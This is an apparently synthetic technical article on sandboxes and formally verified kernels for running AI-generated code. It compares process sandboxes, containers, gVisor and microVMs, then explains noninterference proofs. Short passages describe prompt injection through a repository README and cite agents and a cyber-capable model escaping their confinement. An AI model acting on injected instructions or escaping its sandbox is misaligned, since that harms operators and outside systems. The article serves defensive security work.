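# Verified isolation kernels and sandboxes for running model-generated code

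## What an isolation layer must do for model-written code

An isolation layer is the software and hardware that keep a running program from reading or changing anything its operator hasn't given it access to. Operating systems have had such layers since the 1960s, when users began to share machines and couldn't vouch for each other's programs. Isolation layers are now also used for AI agents, in which a language model carries out a task by calling software tools. The model writes the program moments before it runs, and usually nobody reads it. Most of the layers that agents use rely on careful engineering and testing. For a few, including the small operating-system kernel seL4, researchers have written mathematical proofs of isolation and had a computer check every step.

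### One step of an agent

The model executes nothing itself. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, it emits a structured request, and ordinary software runs the operation and returns the result. That software is called the harness. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt assembled from the user's request and standing instructions. The model replies with either a message for the user or a tool call. A call to the shell tool consists of a command and optional settings, such as a working directory and a time limit. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating the cycle until a reply contains no tool call.

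A worked example in Anthropic's documentation starts with a request to fix the failing tests in one file. The model issues a call to run the test suite, and the harness runs it and returns three failures as text. The model then issues calls to read the source file and its tests. In a session like this, the model may also write a script, such as one that generates test data, and call the harness to run it. The script then runs with all of the harness's permissions unless an isolation layer removes some.

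The Codex harness also puts a description of the sandbox into the prompt, including which folders the model may write to. This description helps the model plan but does not enforce these limits. The sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex supplies, and Bolin notes that tools from outside servers must provide their own guardrails. A claim that "the agent is sandboxed" may therefore be true of only some of its tools.

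### Why the script counts as hostile

A script can do damage that nobody intended. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026), which describes a process sandbox for Linux, gives examples from a developer's own machine: a stray recursive delete, a read of a private login key, and a download piped into the shell. *LACUNA* (2026), a system in which a model fills gaps in a running program, is motivated by the same concern, that even a well-meaning model is an unreliable programmer.

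The intent behind model-written code may also come from someone else. Language models do not reliably separate their instructions from other text in the prompt, so they can obey commands placed in a web page or file, an attack called prompt injection. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, describes a coding assistant that clones a popular project whose README tells any AI reading it to download and execute a file, which the assistant can do because it has a shell tool. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) reports an older benchmark that ran 1,054 test cases against 30 agents, in which the attack succeeded against a GPT-4 agent in roughly one case in four. Current models will have different rates, so an isolation layer whose safety depended on that rate would need reassessing with every model release.

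So the usual approach is to assume the worst. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) lets the attacker choose which content the model treats as an instruction and when the model obeys, with arguments computed from everything in the agent's memory, including secrets. *LACUNA* treats the model as potentially byzantine, a term from distributed computing for a component that may behave in any way. Agents can also cause harm without an outside attacker. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, the cryptographer Green (2026) recounts several cases from 2026 in which agents under test escaped their confinement and entered other organisations' systems.

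Inspecting a script before running it is not enough, because no general procedure can correctly decide whether every program is safe. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever delete the user's files. Someone could then write a program that runs the checker on its own text, deletes the files if the answer is "safe", and exits without deleting them if the answer is "unsafe", so either answer would be wrong. The argument comes from Alan Turing's 1936 work, and Rice's theorem of 1953 extends it to every non-trivial property of what programs compute. Practical checkers avoid the problem by rejecting some safe programs. *LACUNA* does this with a type checker, which is reasonable when all the code is in one strict language. A checker can establish much less when an agent installs packages and runs shell commands.

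A proof about the isolation layer avoids the difficulty by showing that no program *p* run by layer *L* can reach anything outside its allotment. The proof requires analysing only *L*, whose code is fixed and known in advance. Such a proof is possible because a program can affect the rest of the machine in only a few ways, which the hardware determines.

### Privilege, memory and devices

A processor executes every instruction in some privilege mode, and ordinary programs run in user mode. If a program in user mode attempts an instruction that would reconfigure the machine, the processor causes a trap, which suspends the program and jumps to a fixed entry point in the kernel, the privileged core of the operating system. Programs make such a jump deliberately, using a system call, to open a file or a network connection. Linux has roughly 340 system calls, backed by tens of millions of lines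 of C, according to shayon.dev's *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* (2026). A hostile program can pass arguments of its choosing to the kernel through each of them.

Page tables control which memory a program can access. A program uses virtual addresses, and on each access the processor's memory management unit looks up the address in a table that the kernel maintains. The entry gives the physical location of that page and records whether the program may read, write or execute it. If there is no valid entry, the access faults. Two programs whose tables share no physical pages cannot access each other's memory, provided neither can edit the tables.

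A virtual machine adds a second set of page tables. The confined system, called the guest, has its own kernel, which manages the first set. The hypervisor, the privileged software that runs virtual machines, keeps the second set where the guest cannot reach it. Arm (2019) calls the guest's lookup stage 1 and the hypervisor's lookup stage 2. If a script writes to virtual address 0x4000, for example, the guest kernel's table might translate this to 0x9000, which the guest treats as a physical address, and the hypervisor's table would then translate 0x9000 to the real location, 0x52000. A script that takes over the guest kernel can rewrite the first table, but it still cannot reach memory that the hypervisor never mapped, because trying to do so causes a trap into the hypervisor. Where the two tables grant different permissions, the stricter one normally applies.

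Arm's guide and RISC-V's *"H" Extension for Hypervisor Support, Version 1.0* give the modes different names, but they line up closely:

| What runs there | Arm | RISC-V |
|---|---|---|
| Program inside a guest | EL0 | VU-mode |
| Guest kernel | EL1 | VS-mode |
| Hypervisor | EL2 | HS-mode |
| Firmware | EL3 | M-mode |

Intel and AMD processors have a separate guest mode and their own second-stage tables, which Intel calls extended page tables and AMD calls nested page tables.

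A guest also uses a disk and a network card, which are often emulated in software. The hypervisor leaves the device's addresses unmapped in the second-stage table. When the guest reads one, the processor traps and reports the address, the size of the access and the register that should receive the value. Host software computes the value a real device would have returned, puts it in the register and resumes the guest at the next instruction. The program that does this for one virtual machine is its virtual machine monitor (VMM), and it may run without privilege. Because the VMM processes input from the guest, a bug in it can let the guest escape the virtual machine.

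Many physical devices read and write memory directly, without going through the processor, and Arm points out that the second-stage tables do not constrain them. A guest that controls such a device could use it to overwrite the memory of another guest or the hypervisor. An IOMMU, which Arm calls the System MMU, is hardware that prevents this by translating the addresses a device uses through tables the hypervisor controls. An IOMMU built to the RISC-V specification can apply both stages of translation to a device that a guest operates. This matters for agents that need a physical graphics processor inside the virtual machine.

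The proof covers every program by induction on the state of the machine. A state is safe if the tables give the script access only to its own memory, the device tables restrict its devices in the same way, and the kernel's own records are consistent. Start-up must produce a safe state. After that, any ordinary user-mode instruction keeps the state safe because the hardware checks it against the tables. A trap or system call runs kernel code, so the proof must show that the kernel leaves the state safe for every possible argument. The state then stays safe however long the script runs. The script can influence the kernel only through the arguments it passes and the order of its calls, and the proof covers every combination of these.

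### What the layer protects and what it depends on

Security engineers sort the aims of isolation into confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that a confined script cannot obtain data outside its allotment, and integrity means that it cannot change that data. Availability means that it cannot stop other programs from getting their share of processor time, memory and other resources. A layer can provide one of these without the others. For example, it may prevent a script from obtaining or changing outside data but still let an endless loop in the script use up processor time that other programs need.

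All of these properties are defined relative to the access the operator grants. If a script may read a password and open any network connection, it can send the password away without breaking any isolation property, which is why shayon.dev calls network policy the other half of isolation. The script's output is another permitted channel. Whatever the script prints goes into the model's next prompt, and that text may include an injected instruction.

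The trusted computing base (TCB) is every component whose failure could break a given security property, so its contents depend on the property. Dehghantanha describes the model as an "untrusted code generator" but counts its weights in the TCB, along with the system prompt, the sandbox and the store of secrets. That is sensible when the concern is the behaviour of a whole agent system, since a tampered model could misuse every permission it has. But the model should not be in the TCB for the narrower property that a script cannot read the host's files, because the isolation layer has to enforce that property whatever code the model writes.

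The code that must still be trusted can be large. Wang and Zheng wrote their sandbox in about 7,000 lines of code. They state that they trust the host's Linux kernel and the software that embeds the sandbox, and they leave kernel vulnerabilities, side channels (indirect leaks, for example through timing) and deliberate exhaustion of kernel resources out of scope. Verifying all 7,000 lines would still leave tens of millions of lines of kernel code unverified. This is why verification projects have mostly begun with small kernels.

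### What a machine-checked proof establishes

A function that copies a buffer, a block of *n* bytes, is enough to show the method:

```c
void copy(char *dst, const char *src, size_t n) {
    for (size_t i = 0; i < n; i++)
        dst[i] = src[i];
}
```

Its specification has a precondition, which must hold before the call, and a postcondition, which must hold afterwards. The precondition is that `src` and `dst` each point to at least *n* bytes of valid memory and that the two regions do not overlap. The postcondition is that `dst[i]` equals the original `src[i]` for every *i* from 0 to *n* − 1, and that every byte outside the destination, except local variables, is unchanged. The last requirement is the important one for isolation, because without it a function that copied correctly but also overwrote a page table would meet the specification.

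Proving this for every *n* requires an invariant, a fact that holds each time round the loop. Here, the invariant is that the first *i* bytes are in place and nothing else has changed. It holds at the start, when *i* is 0, and each pass preserves it. When the loop stops, *i* equals *n*, and the invariant becomes the postcondition. If the loop condition were `i <= n` instead, the last pass would write to `dst[n]`, one byte past the end. The proof would fail at that write because the precondition doesn't guarantee that the byte is valid. A test might well pass if the byte happened to be unused.

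The specification guarantees nothing if the caller breaks the precondition. Inside a kernel, the caller may be the hostile script, which can't be relied on to meet it, so the kernel has to check the address and length itself before it calls `copy`. The proof has to show that those checks are sufficient.

Refinement extends this from one function to a system. The specification can describe the copy as a single step that gives the destination the same contents as the source. The code needs *n* steps, and a faster version might move eight bytes at a time. Each version refines the specification if the specification allows all of its externally visible behaviour. Large projects build a chain of refinements from an abstract description of the kernel, through a detailed design, to the source code and sometimes the machine code. If the abstract description rules out writes outside a program's memory,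 the code at the end of the chain will not make any.

Two kinds of tool check such arguments. A proof assistant, such as Isabelle/HOL or Rocq (formerly Coq), uses a small core of trusted code to verify every step of a proof. It can express almost any mathematical statement, including inductions over unlimited runs, but a person or a machine has to find the proof. An SMT solver automatically searches for values that satisfy a logical formula about numbers, bits and arrays. The user asks it for a counterexample, such as an *i* and an *n* for which the loop writes outside the buffer. If it proves that none exist, the property holds. For the faulty loop, the solver would return *i* = *n*, which shows the programmer the error. However, the solver runs out of time on some formulas, and loops usually need an invariant from elsewhere. The solver is also a large program that becomes part of the TCB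 unless a separate checker confirms its answers.

Testing cannot replace either. A 16-byte source buffer alone has 2^128 possible contents, and hostile code will search for an untested case. But tests run the real machine code on a real chip, so they can expose compiler bugs or hardware faults that a proof about source code assumes are absent.

For any verified system, then, we can ask which property is proved, of which code, and under which assumptions. For `copy`, the property is that the destination receives the right bytes and the rest of memory stays the same. The proof covers the four lines of C, not the instructions a compiler makes from them. It assumes that the caller meets the precondition, that the proof tool's model of C is accurate, and that no other thread or device writes to either buffer while the loop runs.

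## The sandboxes agents run in today

A small survey suggests that most coding agents run without any isolation layer. Of the 68 informally recruited users surveyed in *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026), fewer than 40% ran their coding agent in a sandbox. Most sandboxes in use follow one of four designs, none of which has a proof of isolation. The designs differ in which code handles a script's requests, such as opening the file `/home/dev/notes.txt` or connecting to a server on port 443, and therefore in how much code must be free of exploitable bugs.

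### Restricted processes

The lightest design runs the script as an ordinary process on the host's Linux kernel and restricts its permissions, mainly with two kernel features, seccomp and Landlock. Seccomp attaches a small filter program to the process, and the kernel runs the filter at the start of every system call. The filter receives the call's number and the raw values of its arguments. A file name reaches the kernel as a memory address, so seccomp can block opening files altogether but can't allow some files and block others. Landlock adds this control by attaching a list of permitted directories and network ports to the process. The kernel checks the list after working out which file a path refers to.

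Sandlock, the sandbox that Wang and Zheng built, uses both seccomp and Landlock. When the script opens `notes.txt`, the seccomp filter lets the call through and Landlock allows or refuses it, normally without running any code outside the kernel. Landlock can also allow or refuse the network request if the policy restricts only ports. If the policy names particular servers, the kernel suspends the call and notifies a supervisor process. The supervisor copies the destination address out of the script's memory and, if the address is on the permitted list, makes the connection itself using that copy. If it approved the original call instead, another thread of the script could change the address after the check, and the kernel would connect to the new one.

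Every system call that passes the filter still reaches the host kernel, where a single exploitable bug may let a script escape. Sandlock's protection of availability is weaker still. It limits memory by adding up the address space a script requests, which misses some kinds of memory growth. Wang and Zheng concede that cgroups, the kernel's own resource limits, are stronger against a script that tries to exhaust memory.

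According to Prasakis, the built-in sandboxes of Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and Grok Build rely on operating-system controls or a language runtime. The open-source tool nono uses Landlock on Linux and Seatbelt, Apple's counterpart, on macOS. Prasakis considers containers weaker than virtual machines but declines to rank Seatbelt against them, because the ranking depends on the attack.

### Containers

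A container is also a set of processes on the host's kernel. Linux namespaces give these processes their own file tree, process list and network interfaces, and cgroups cap their memory and processor time. The host kernel still handles the script's request for `notes.txt`, but it looks for the path in the container's file tree. If the operator hasn't mounted the developer's home directory there, the kernel won't find the file. The network request leaves through a virtual interface, and the host kernel forwards it according to the operator's rules.

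Containers were designed to package and deploy software, and they isolate it only as well as the kernel they share with the host. Podala Narasimha (2026) notes in *Containing the Autonomous Operator* that one kernel vulnerability is enough for an escape. Docker normally adds a seccomp filter that blocks some system calls, but the filter has to allow the many others that ordinary programs need. Among the agent sandboxes that Prasakis lists, Yolobox and AIO run the agent in a container, and OpenSandbox does so by default, with a virtual machine as an option.

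### gVisor

Google's gVisor puts a second kernel, the Sentry, between the script and the host. The Sentry is an ordinary user-mode program written in Go that reimplements the Linux system calls. According to Google Cloud's *Isolate workloads by using GKE Sandbox*, it intercepts most system calls and handles them for the host kernel.

When the script opens `notes.txt`, the processor still traps into the host kernel, but the host kernel passes the call to the Sentry instead of carrying it out. The Sentry looks up the path in its own records and gets the contents from the host through a much smaller set of calls. A helper process, the gofer, controls which host files the Sentry can reach. For the network request, the Sentry runs its own TCP/IP code and gives the host finished packets to send.

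The Sentry runs under a seccomp filter, so a script that exploits a bug in the Sentry would usually need a second bug to escape, in the part of the host kernel that the filter leaves exposed. The drawback is that this design needs several hundred thousand lines of new code that must closely match Linux's behavior. Wang and Zheng point out that build tools relying on subtle details of system calls may run into problems.

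Google offers gVisor on its managed service for Kubernetes, the system that schedules containers across many machines. AWS Labs publishes a reference setup for Amazon's equivalent service that lets the operator choose between a standard container and gVisor for each agent.

### MicroVMs

A microVM has its own guest kernel, which handles the script's system calls. To open `notes.txt`, the guest kernel searches the virtual disk. If the data it needs is already in the guest's memory, the host is not involved. Otherwise the guest kernel writes a request for the disk blocks into a queue in shared memory and notifies the virtual disk. The notification causes a trap into KVM, the part of the Linux kernel that acts as a hypervisor. KVM signals the VMM, here Amazon's Firecracker, which takes the request from the queue, reads the blocks from a file on the host and copies them into the guest's memory.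 A network request follows a similar route. The guest kernel builds the packet, Firecracker takes it from another queue, and the host kernel sends it on through a virtual network interface.

The host never interprets the path `/home/dev/notes.txt`, and a bug in the guest kernel gives the script control only of its own virtual machine. An escape requires a bug in Firecracker, in KVM or in the host kernel code that they use. Firecracker's developers put its size at about 50,000 lines of Rust in 2020, compared with more than 1.4 million lines for QEMU, a virtual machine monitor that can emulate a wide range of hardware.

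Kata Containers runs each Kubernetes pod, a group of containers scheduled together, in a lightweight virtual machine. Kata works with several virtual machine monitors (VMMs), so the amount of code an operator has to trust depends on which one is used. The example in the Kubernetes documentation for Agent Sandbox, a project for running agent workloads, uses Kata with QEMU.

Hosted services for model-written code mostly use microVMs. Vercel says that each of its sandboxes runs inside a Firecracker microVM, and Prasakis reports the same of E2B. AWS's *Run isolated sandboxes with full lifecycle control* announces Lambda MicroVMs, also built on Firecracker, for code that users or AI systems generate. According to InfoQ (2026), Azure runs its dynamic sessions in microVMs on Microsoft's Hyper-V hypervisor. The Stack reports that Azure also uses Kata to isolate pods in its Kubernetes service.

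### Start-up and running costs

The start-up times below come from Wang and Zheng's comparison. The Linux kernel's total size is an overestimate of how much code a script can attack, because much of the kernel is drivers for hardware that a given machine doesn't have.

| Design | Code that must be free of exploitable bugs | Approximate size | Start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted process (Sandlock) | Supervisor and host kernel | 7,000 lines, plus Linux at tens of millions | 6 ms |
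| Container (Docker) | Container runtime and host kernel | Linux at tens of millions | 300 ms |
| gVisor | Sentry, and the host kernel code it uses | Several hundred thousand lines, plus part of Linux | 200 ms |
| MicroVM (Firecracker) | Firecracker, KVM, and the host kernel code they use | 50,000 lines, plus part of Linux | 100 ms |

Docker is the slowest here even though it doesn't add a second kernel. Wang and Zheng attribute this to how Docker manages images and namespaces, which suits a service that runs for weeks better than a command that takes 50 milliseconds.

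An agent may run dozens of commands a minute. At 30 commands a minute, starting a fresh sandbox for each would take 9 seconds of every minute with Docker, 3 with Firecracker and about 0.2 with Sandlock. Services usually avoid this delay by keeping one sandbox for a whole session. In the AWS guide to running Anthropic's Claude Managed Agents in Lambda MicroVMs, sessions can last up to eight hours, and each machine resumes from a saved snapshot in anywhere from under a second to several seconds. Reusing a sandbox is less secure because whatever a hostile script leaves behind is still there when the next script runs. Podala Narasimha advises using a new sandbox for each session and warns against reusing one for different users.

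Once the sandbox is running, how much it slows a script depends on how often the script calls the kernel. Wang and Zheng ran the database server Redis under Sandlock and found no measurable loss of throughput. In a microVM, the script's ordinary instructions run directly on the processor and its system calls stay inside the guest, so most of the extra work comes from disk and network traffic. gVisor adds work to each system call, so it barely slows a long numerical calculation but can considerably slow the installation of a package with thousands of small files.

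### AWS Nitro Sandboxes

MicroVMs are awkward to use on a rented cloud server because the server is usually a virtual machine already. The customer can nest the microVM inside that virtual machine, as with Google's microVM option, or rent a whole physical machine, as in AWS's guide to running Kata on EKS, its Kubernetes service.

Nitro Sandboxes, which AWS launched on November 9, 2026, remove that choice. They give a Kubernetes pod, or a task in Amazon's container service, a virtual machine with a separate kernel. This machine runs beside the customer's server, known as the parent instance, and not inside it (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026, *AWS Rolls Out Nitro Sandboxes to Give Containers Their Own VM Security*). The parent launches the sandbox and gives up some of its processor time and memory to it. The Nitro hypervisor, which already separates AWS customers from one another, keeps the two apart.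 AWS says computation and memory access run at close to native speed.

A script trying to escape must now get past the Nitro hypervisor rather than the parent's Linux kernel. The hypervisor does little beyond dividing up processors and memory, because AWS moved virtual networking and storage onto separate computers in the same enclosure. InfoQ's *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Put Each EKS Pod in its Own MicroVM* (2026) calls each sandbox a Firecracker microVM. Even if Firecracker supplies the devices, the Nitro hypervisor provides the separation that Vaughan-Nichols describes.

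AWS Nitro Sandboxes have two modes. The isolated mode protects the parent and neighbouring workloads from the script, but it trusts the parent. The confidential mode also protects the sandbox from whoever administers the parent. *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Give AI Agents Hardware Isolation* (Cross, 2026) describes how, in the confidential mode, the hypervisor produces a signed statement of which code is running, and Amazon's key service can withhold decryption keys until it receives a matching statement. Neither mode stops a script from sending data over a connection that the operator has allowed.

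AWS supports Nitro Sandboxes on most Nitro-based instance types in all its commercial regions, Cross reports. According to InfoQ, a sandbox cannot take direct control of a graphics processor, there can be at most five sandboxes per virtual processor, and sandboxes get half the compute on instances whose cores each run two threads. An instance type that supports Nitro Sandboxes doesn't necessarily run the formally verified component that Saidi introduces in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*.

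### Formal checks in Firecracker

Firecracker's developers formally check parts of its code with Kani, a model checker for Rust. These parts include the limiter that stops one guest from taking more than its share of disk or network traffic, and the code that reads the shared queues. A developer writes a harness, which resembles a unit test but leaves the inputs unspecified. Kani turns the harness and the function it calls into a formula for a solver, which searches for an input that makes the function crash or violate a stated condition. For the queue code, a harness can cover every request up to a fixed size.

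This is worthwhile, because the queues hold data that a hostile guest controls. But each harness covers only the functions it calls, under the assumptions its author wrote down, so a set of harnesses is not a proof about the whole VMM. Even a complete proof of Firecracker would not cover the host kernel or KVM, which sets up the second-stage page tables. If KVM mistakenly mapped a page of another guest's memory into the script's virtual machine, the script could read it with ordinary instructions, without any Firecracker code running.

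### Escapes from virtual machines

*VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (Dinaburg, 2026) describes an August 2026 test in which a cyber-capable model escaped an ordinary virtual machine three times. A month earlier, Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026) reported a flaw in KVM, on both Intel and AMD processors, that could give a guest full control of its host.

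A microVM is a harder target than an ordinary virtual machine. A general-purpose VMM such as QEMU can emulate dozens of devices, while Firecracker emulates a handful, so many of the bugs a guest might exploit in QEMU have no equivalent in Firecracker. In production, Firecracker also runs as a restricted process, with a seccomp filter and a nearly empty file tree, so a script that takes it over faces much the same obstacles as one that starts out under Sandlock.

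These measures make an escape harder, but neither does much about a flaw in KVM. KVM runs inside the host kernel, so a guest that exploits it bypasses both Firecracker and the restrictions on Firecracker's process. Operators therefore rely on finding and patching these flaws quickly. Vercel offered a $1 million reward pool for breaks in its sandbox until September 1, 2026. It paid only for live demonstrations and promised to ship fixes as it confirmed findings. E2B, writing about a different Linux flaw that endangered containers, suggests that customers ask a provider whether it has patched every host kernel and how long it was exposed. But a patch can come only after somebody reports the flaw, and a model that can find new flaws may find it first. Operators can still limit what an escape exposes by keeping credentials and other customers' data off the machine.

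## How isolation is defined formally

A script can learn something it shouldn't without escaping its sandbox. In *Noninterference specifications for secure systems*, Nelson, Bornholt and colleagues give the example of a kernel that allocates memory to all its programs from one shared pool. A script could estimate how much memory the other programs are using by requesting more until a request fails, without touching their pages. A rule listing the pages each program may read doesn't forbid this. Formal definitions of isolation therefore usually require that what a script observes not depend on anything outside its allotment.

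### Noninterference

Goguen and Meseguer formally defined this idea as noninterference in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982). The version here follows Rushby's *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (1992), which treats a computer as a machine with states, actions and outputs. An action, such as a system call, moves the machine to a new state and returns an output. Each action belongs to a domain, which is a party such as a script or the host, and a policy states which domains may influence which others.

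An example machine has a public register *p*, which starts at 5, and a private register *k*, which starts at 1. It has two domains, the script and the host, and the policy lets the script influence the host but not the reverse. The host has an action `set(n)`, which stores *n* in *k*. The script has the actions `read`, which returns the value of *p*, and `inc`, which adds 1 to *p*.

The purge function takes a sequence of actions and an observer, and deletes every action by a domain that may not influence that observer. With the script as observer, purging `set(9), inc, set(4)` leaves only `inc`. The machine is secure if the following holds for every sequence α and every action *a* that comes next:

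```
output(run(s0, α), a) = output(run(s0, purge(α, dom(a))), a)
```

`s0` is the starting state, `run(s0, α)` is the state after the actions in α, and `dom(a)` is the domain that performs *a*. In other words, the script must get the same output whether or not the host did anything. The machine passes, with `read` returning 6 both after `set(9), inc, set(4)` and after `inc` alone.

The machine is no longer secure if the script gains another instruction, `add`, which adds *k* to *p*. After `set(9), add`, `read` returns 14. The purged sequence is `add` alone, which runs while *k* is still 1, so `read` returns 6 and the outputs differ.

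The definition doesn't mention page tables or permissions, so it applies to any isolation mechanism. Rushby contrasts it with the older Bell–La Padula model, which has rules about who may "observe" and "alter" data but doesn't define either word. Someone could swap the two meanings and build an obviously insecure system that follows every rule.

### Why one run is not enough

Isolation can also be defined by comparing states. Two states are indistinguishable to a domain if they agree on everything the domain may see. For the script, that means *p* is the same in both, whatever *k* is. Isolation requires that the same actions, started from two indistinguishable states, lead to states that are still indistinguishable. The table applies this requirement to three instructions, starting with *p* at 5.

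| Instruction | Performed by | Effect | New *p* if *k* = 1 | New *p* if *k* = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `inc` | Script | Adds 1 to *p* | 6 | 6 |
| `add` | Script | Adds *k* to *p* | 6 | 14 |
| `clear` | Host | Sets *p* to 0 | 0 | 0 |

When *k* is 1, `inc` and `add` both change *p* from 5 to 6, and neither run is wrong in itself. The leak in `add` shows up only when we compare that run with one in which *k* is 9, so no monitor can establish noninterference by watching one run. A monitor can catch a violation of a rule such as "never write past the end of the buffer", because a single run can break it. A tester can prove a leak by running a program twice with different secrets and getting different outputs, but equal outputs would prove nothing about the secrets the tester didn't try.

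The host's `clear` instruction satisfies the two-state definition but violates the purge definition. It sets *p* to 0 whatever *k* is, so indistinguishable states stay indistinguishable. But deleting `clear` from a sequence changes what the script reads, so the script finds out that the host has acted, though it learns nothing about *k*. Von Oheimb's *Information Flow Control Revisited* calls the two-state property nonleakage. Nonleakage suits systems that protect the contents of memory but treat some activity, such as memory allocation, as public.

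In published proofs, "noninterference" can mean either of these or another variant. Nelson and colleagues examined eleven verified systems, two of them ports of others, and found four kinds of specification. The information-flow theorem for seL4, for instance, is a form of nonleakage. All eleven systems were single-threaded, and extending such proofs to concurrent systems is harder.

### Checking one action at a time

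Both definitions cover action sequences of every length, so the sequences can't be checked one by one. The usual solution is an unwinding theorem, which reduces the task to checking conditions on individual actions (Noce 2026). Rushby's version has three conditions. In these conditions, `s ~u t` means that states *s* and *t* are indistinguishable to domain *u*, and `step(s, a)` is the state that action *a* produces from *s*.

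- **Output consistency:** if `s ~dom(a) t`, then *a* returns the same output in *s* and *t*.
- **Step consistency:** if `s ~u t`, then `step(s, a) ~u step(t, a)`.
- **Local respect:** if the domain that performs *a* may not influence *u*, then `s ~u step(s, a)`.

The original two-register machine meets all three conditions. Outputs are consistent because `read` returns *p*, which is equal in any two states the script can't distinguish. Step consistency holds because `inc` keeps equal values of *p* equal, while `read` and `set(n)` don't change *p*. Local respect matters only for the host's action, `set(n)`, which doesn't change anything the script can see. The conditions hold automatically for the host, because it may see both registers and so two states are indistinguishable to it only if they are identical.

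`add` breaks step consistency. The states with *p* = 5, *k* = 1 and *p* = 5, *k* = 9 look the same to the script, but `add` turns them into states with *p* = 6 and *p* = 14. `clear` satisfies step consistency but breaks local respect, because it changes *p* from 5 to 0 and the script can read *p*.

Comparing a full sequence with its purged copy, both run from the same state, shows why the conditions suffice. If the purge kept the next action, both runs perform it, and step consistency keeps them indistinguishable to the observer. If the purge deleted it, only the full run performs it. By local respect, the observer can't tell the new state from the one before, so the two runs still look alike. By induction, they look alike after any number of actions. Output consistency then ensures that the observer's next action returns the same output in both, as the definition requires.

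Rushby also proved the converse for this definition: every secure machine has some choice of indistinguishability relations that meets the conditions. These relations treat two states as indistinguishable to *u* if no future sequence of actions would let *u* tell them apart. The method is therefore strong enough to verify any secure kernel, although somebody still has to find relations that are practical to work with.

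Rushby shows that access control, such as memory permissions, guarantees noninterference if each action uses only data its domain may observe and changes only locations its domain may alter, and if no location lets one domain pass data to another against the policy. This result assumes that the permissions never change. Rushby notes that two operations in an early application of the Bell–La Padula model leaked information through the permission tables. A kernel that edits page tables while programs run therefore needs a proof that each edit meets the unwinding conditions.

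### Integrity

Confidentiality limits how the host's data can affect what the script sees. Integrity, its dual, requires that the script's actions not affect what the host sees. For the two-register machine, a policy that states both properties forbids influence in either direction and lets the host see only *k*. The script's `add` instruction breaks confidentiality but preserves integrity, since it never changes *k*. An instruction `wipe`, with which the script sets *k* to 0, breaks integrity because it destroys the host's data, but preserves confidentiality because it reveals nothing to the script.

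Local respect rules out `wipe`. Step consistency alone permits it, because `wipe` turns any two states into states with the same *k*. Nelson and colleagues found this gap in the specification of Komodo, a verified monitor that protects programs called enclaves from the operating system. Its integrity property stopped the operating system from overwriting an enclave's memory with data the enclave couldn't observe, but not with zeros. A later version closed the gap by adding local respect. Proofs often state integrity as a separate theorem. The proof for AWS's Nitro Isolation Engine does this, according to a tutorial at PLDI, a programming languages conference.

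Neither property guarantees availability. *Noninterference for Operating System Kernels* (Murray, Matichuk and colleagues) assumes that every action is always possible and always finishes. Under that assumption, a system call that hangs the machine doesn't violate noninterference, so the developers have to rule it out with a separate proof.

### Flows through an intermediary

Many systems have to let information out, but only through a trusted component. Rushby's example is an encryption device that takes in plain messages on its "red" side and sends them to a network from its "black" side. Message bodies must go through the cipher, while headers go through a bypass so that the network can route the messages. This policy is called intransitive because red may influence the cipher and the bypass, and both may influence black, but red may not influence black directly.

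The purge function doesn't work for this policy. With black as the observer, it deletes everything red does, so the definition requires black's output to be the same as if no message had ever arrived. In the 1980s, Haigh and Young proposed keeping an action if a chain of later actions, each permitted by the policy, could carry its effect to the observer. Suppose *H* holds secrets, *D* is trusted to release them, and *L* is the observer. If *H* acts, then *D*, then *H* again, the sequence is *h*, *d*, *h*. The old function leaves only *d*. The new one also keeps the first *h*, because *D* acted after it and could have passed its effect to *L*, but deletes the second *h* because *D* doesn't act again.

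Rushby's unwinding theorem for such policies changes only step consistency. The weaker condition compares two states only if they also look the same to the domain performing the action:

```
if s ~u t and s ~dom(a) t, then step(s, a) ~u step(t, a)
```

A third domain, the releaser, can be added to the version of the register machine in which the host sees both registers. The releaser also sees both registers, and the policy forbids only direct influence from the host on the script. Whether `add` is secure then depends on which domain may use it. If the releaser performs `add`, the condition compares only states that agree on both *p* and *k*, so `add` passes. If the script performs it, the states may differ in *k*, so `add` fails as before.

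A scheduler, the part of a kernel that decides which program runs next, has to influence every domain. If a domain could also influence the scheduler, the scheduler could relay that domain's information to all the others. Murray and colleagues therefore allow the scheduler to influence domains but not to be influenced by them. A scheduler that ran the script only when some private program was idle would violate this policy.

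*On Notions of Causality and Distributed Knowledge* (van der Meyden, 2008) uses five domains to demonstrate a flaw in Haigh and Young's definition. *H1* may influence only *D1*, *H2* may influence only *D2*, and both *D1* and *D2* may influence *L*. The repaired purge function deletes nothing from the sequences *h1, h2, d1, d2* and *h2, h1, d1, d2*, so they remain different, and the definition lets *L* learn whether *h1* or *h2* came first. But *D1* knows only about *h1* and *D2* only about *h2*. Even their combined knowledge doesn't include the order, so *L* must have learned it some other way.

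His alternative, TA-security, gives every domain a record that starts out empty. When a domain acts, each domain it may influence adds to its own record the action and a copy of the actor's record. A domain's observations may depend only on its record. In the example, *L* receives one record containing *h1* and another containing *h2*. Both records are the same whichever action came first, so TA-security forbids the leak.

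This criticism matters less for existing proofs than it may seem to. *Dynamic Intransitive Noninterference Revisited* (2016) cites proofs of intransitive policies for several separation kernels, which are small kernels that divide a machine into compartments. *Architectural Refinement and Notions of Intransitive Noninterference* (van der Meyden, 2012) reports that TA-security corresponds closely to Rushby's unwinding conditions. A proof that establishes those conditions therefore gives the stronger guarantee, even if its main theorem uses the weaker definition. Murray and colleagues had not settled whether the same is true of their own conditions, which also cover nondeterministic systems.

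### Why secure specifications can have insecure refinements

Verification teams prefer to prove that a short specification is secure and then show that the code refines it. Murray and colleagues estimate that reasoning about seL4's specification takes a tenth of the effort of reasoning about its code. This approach works only if refinement preserves the security property, and for many definitions of information flow it doesn't.

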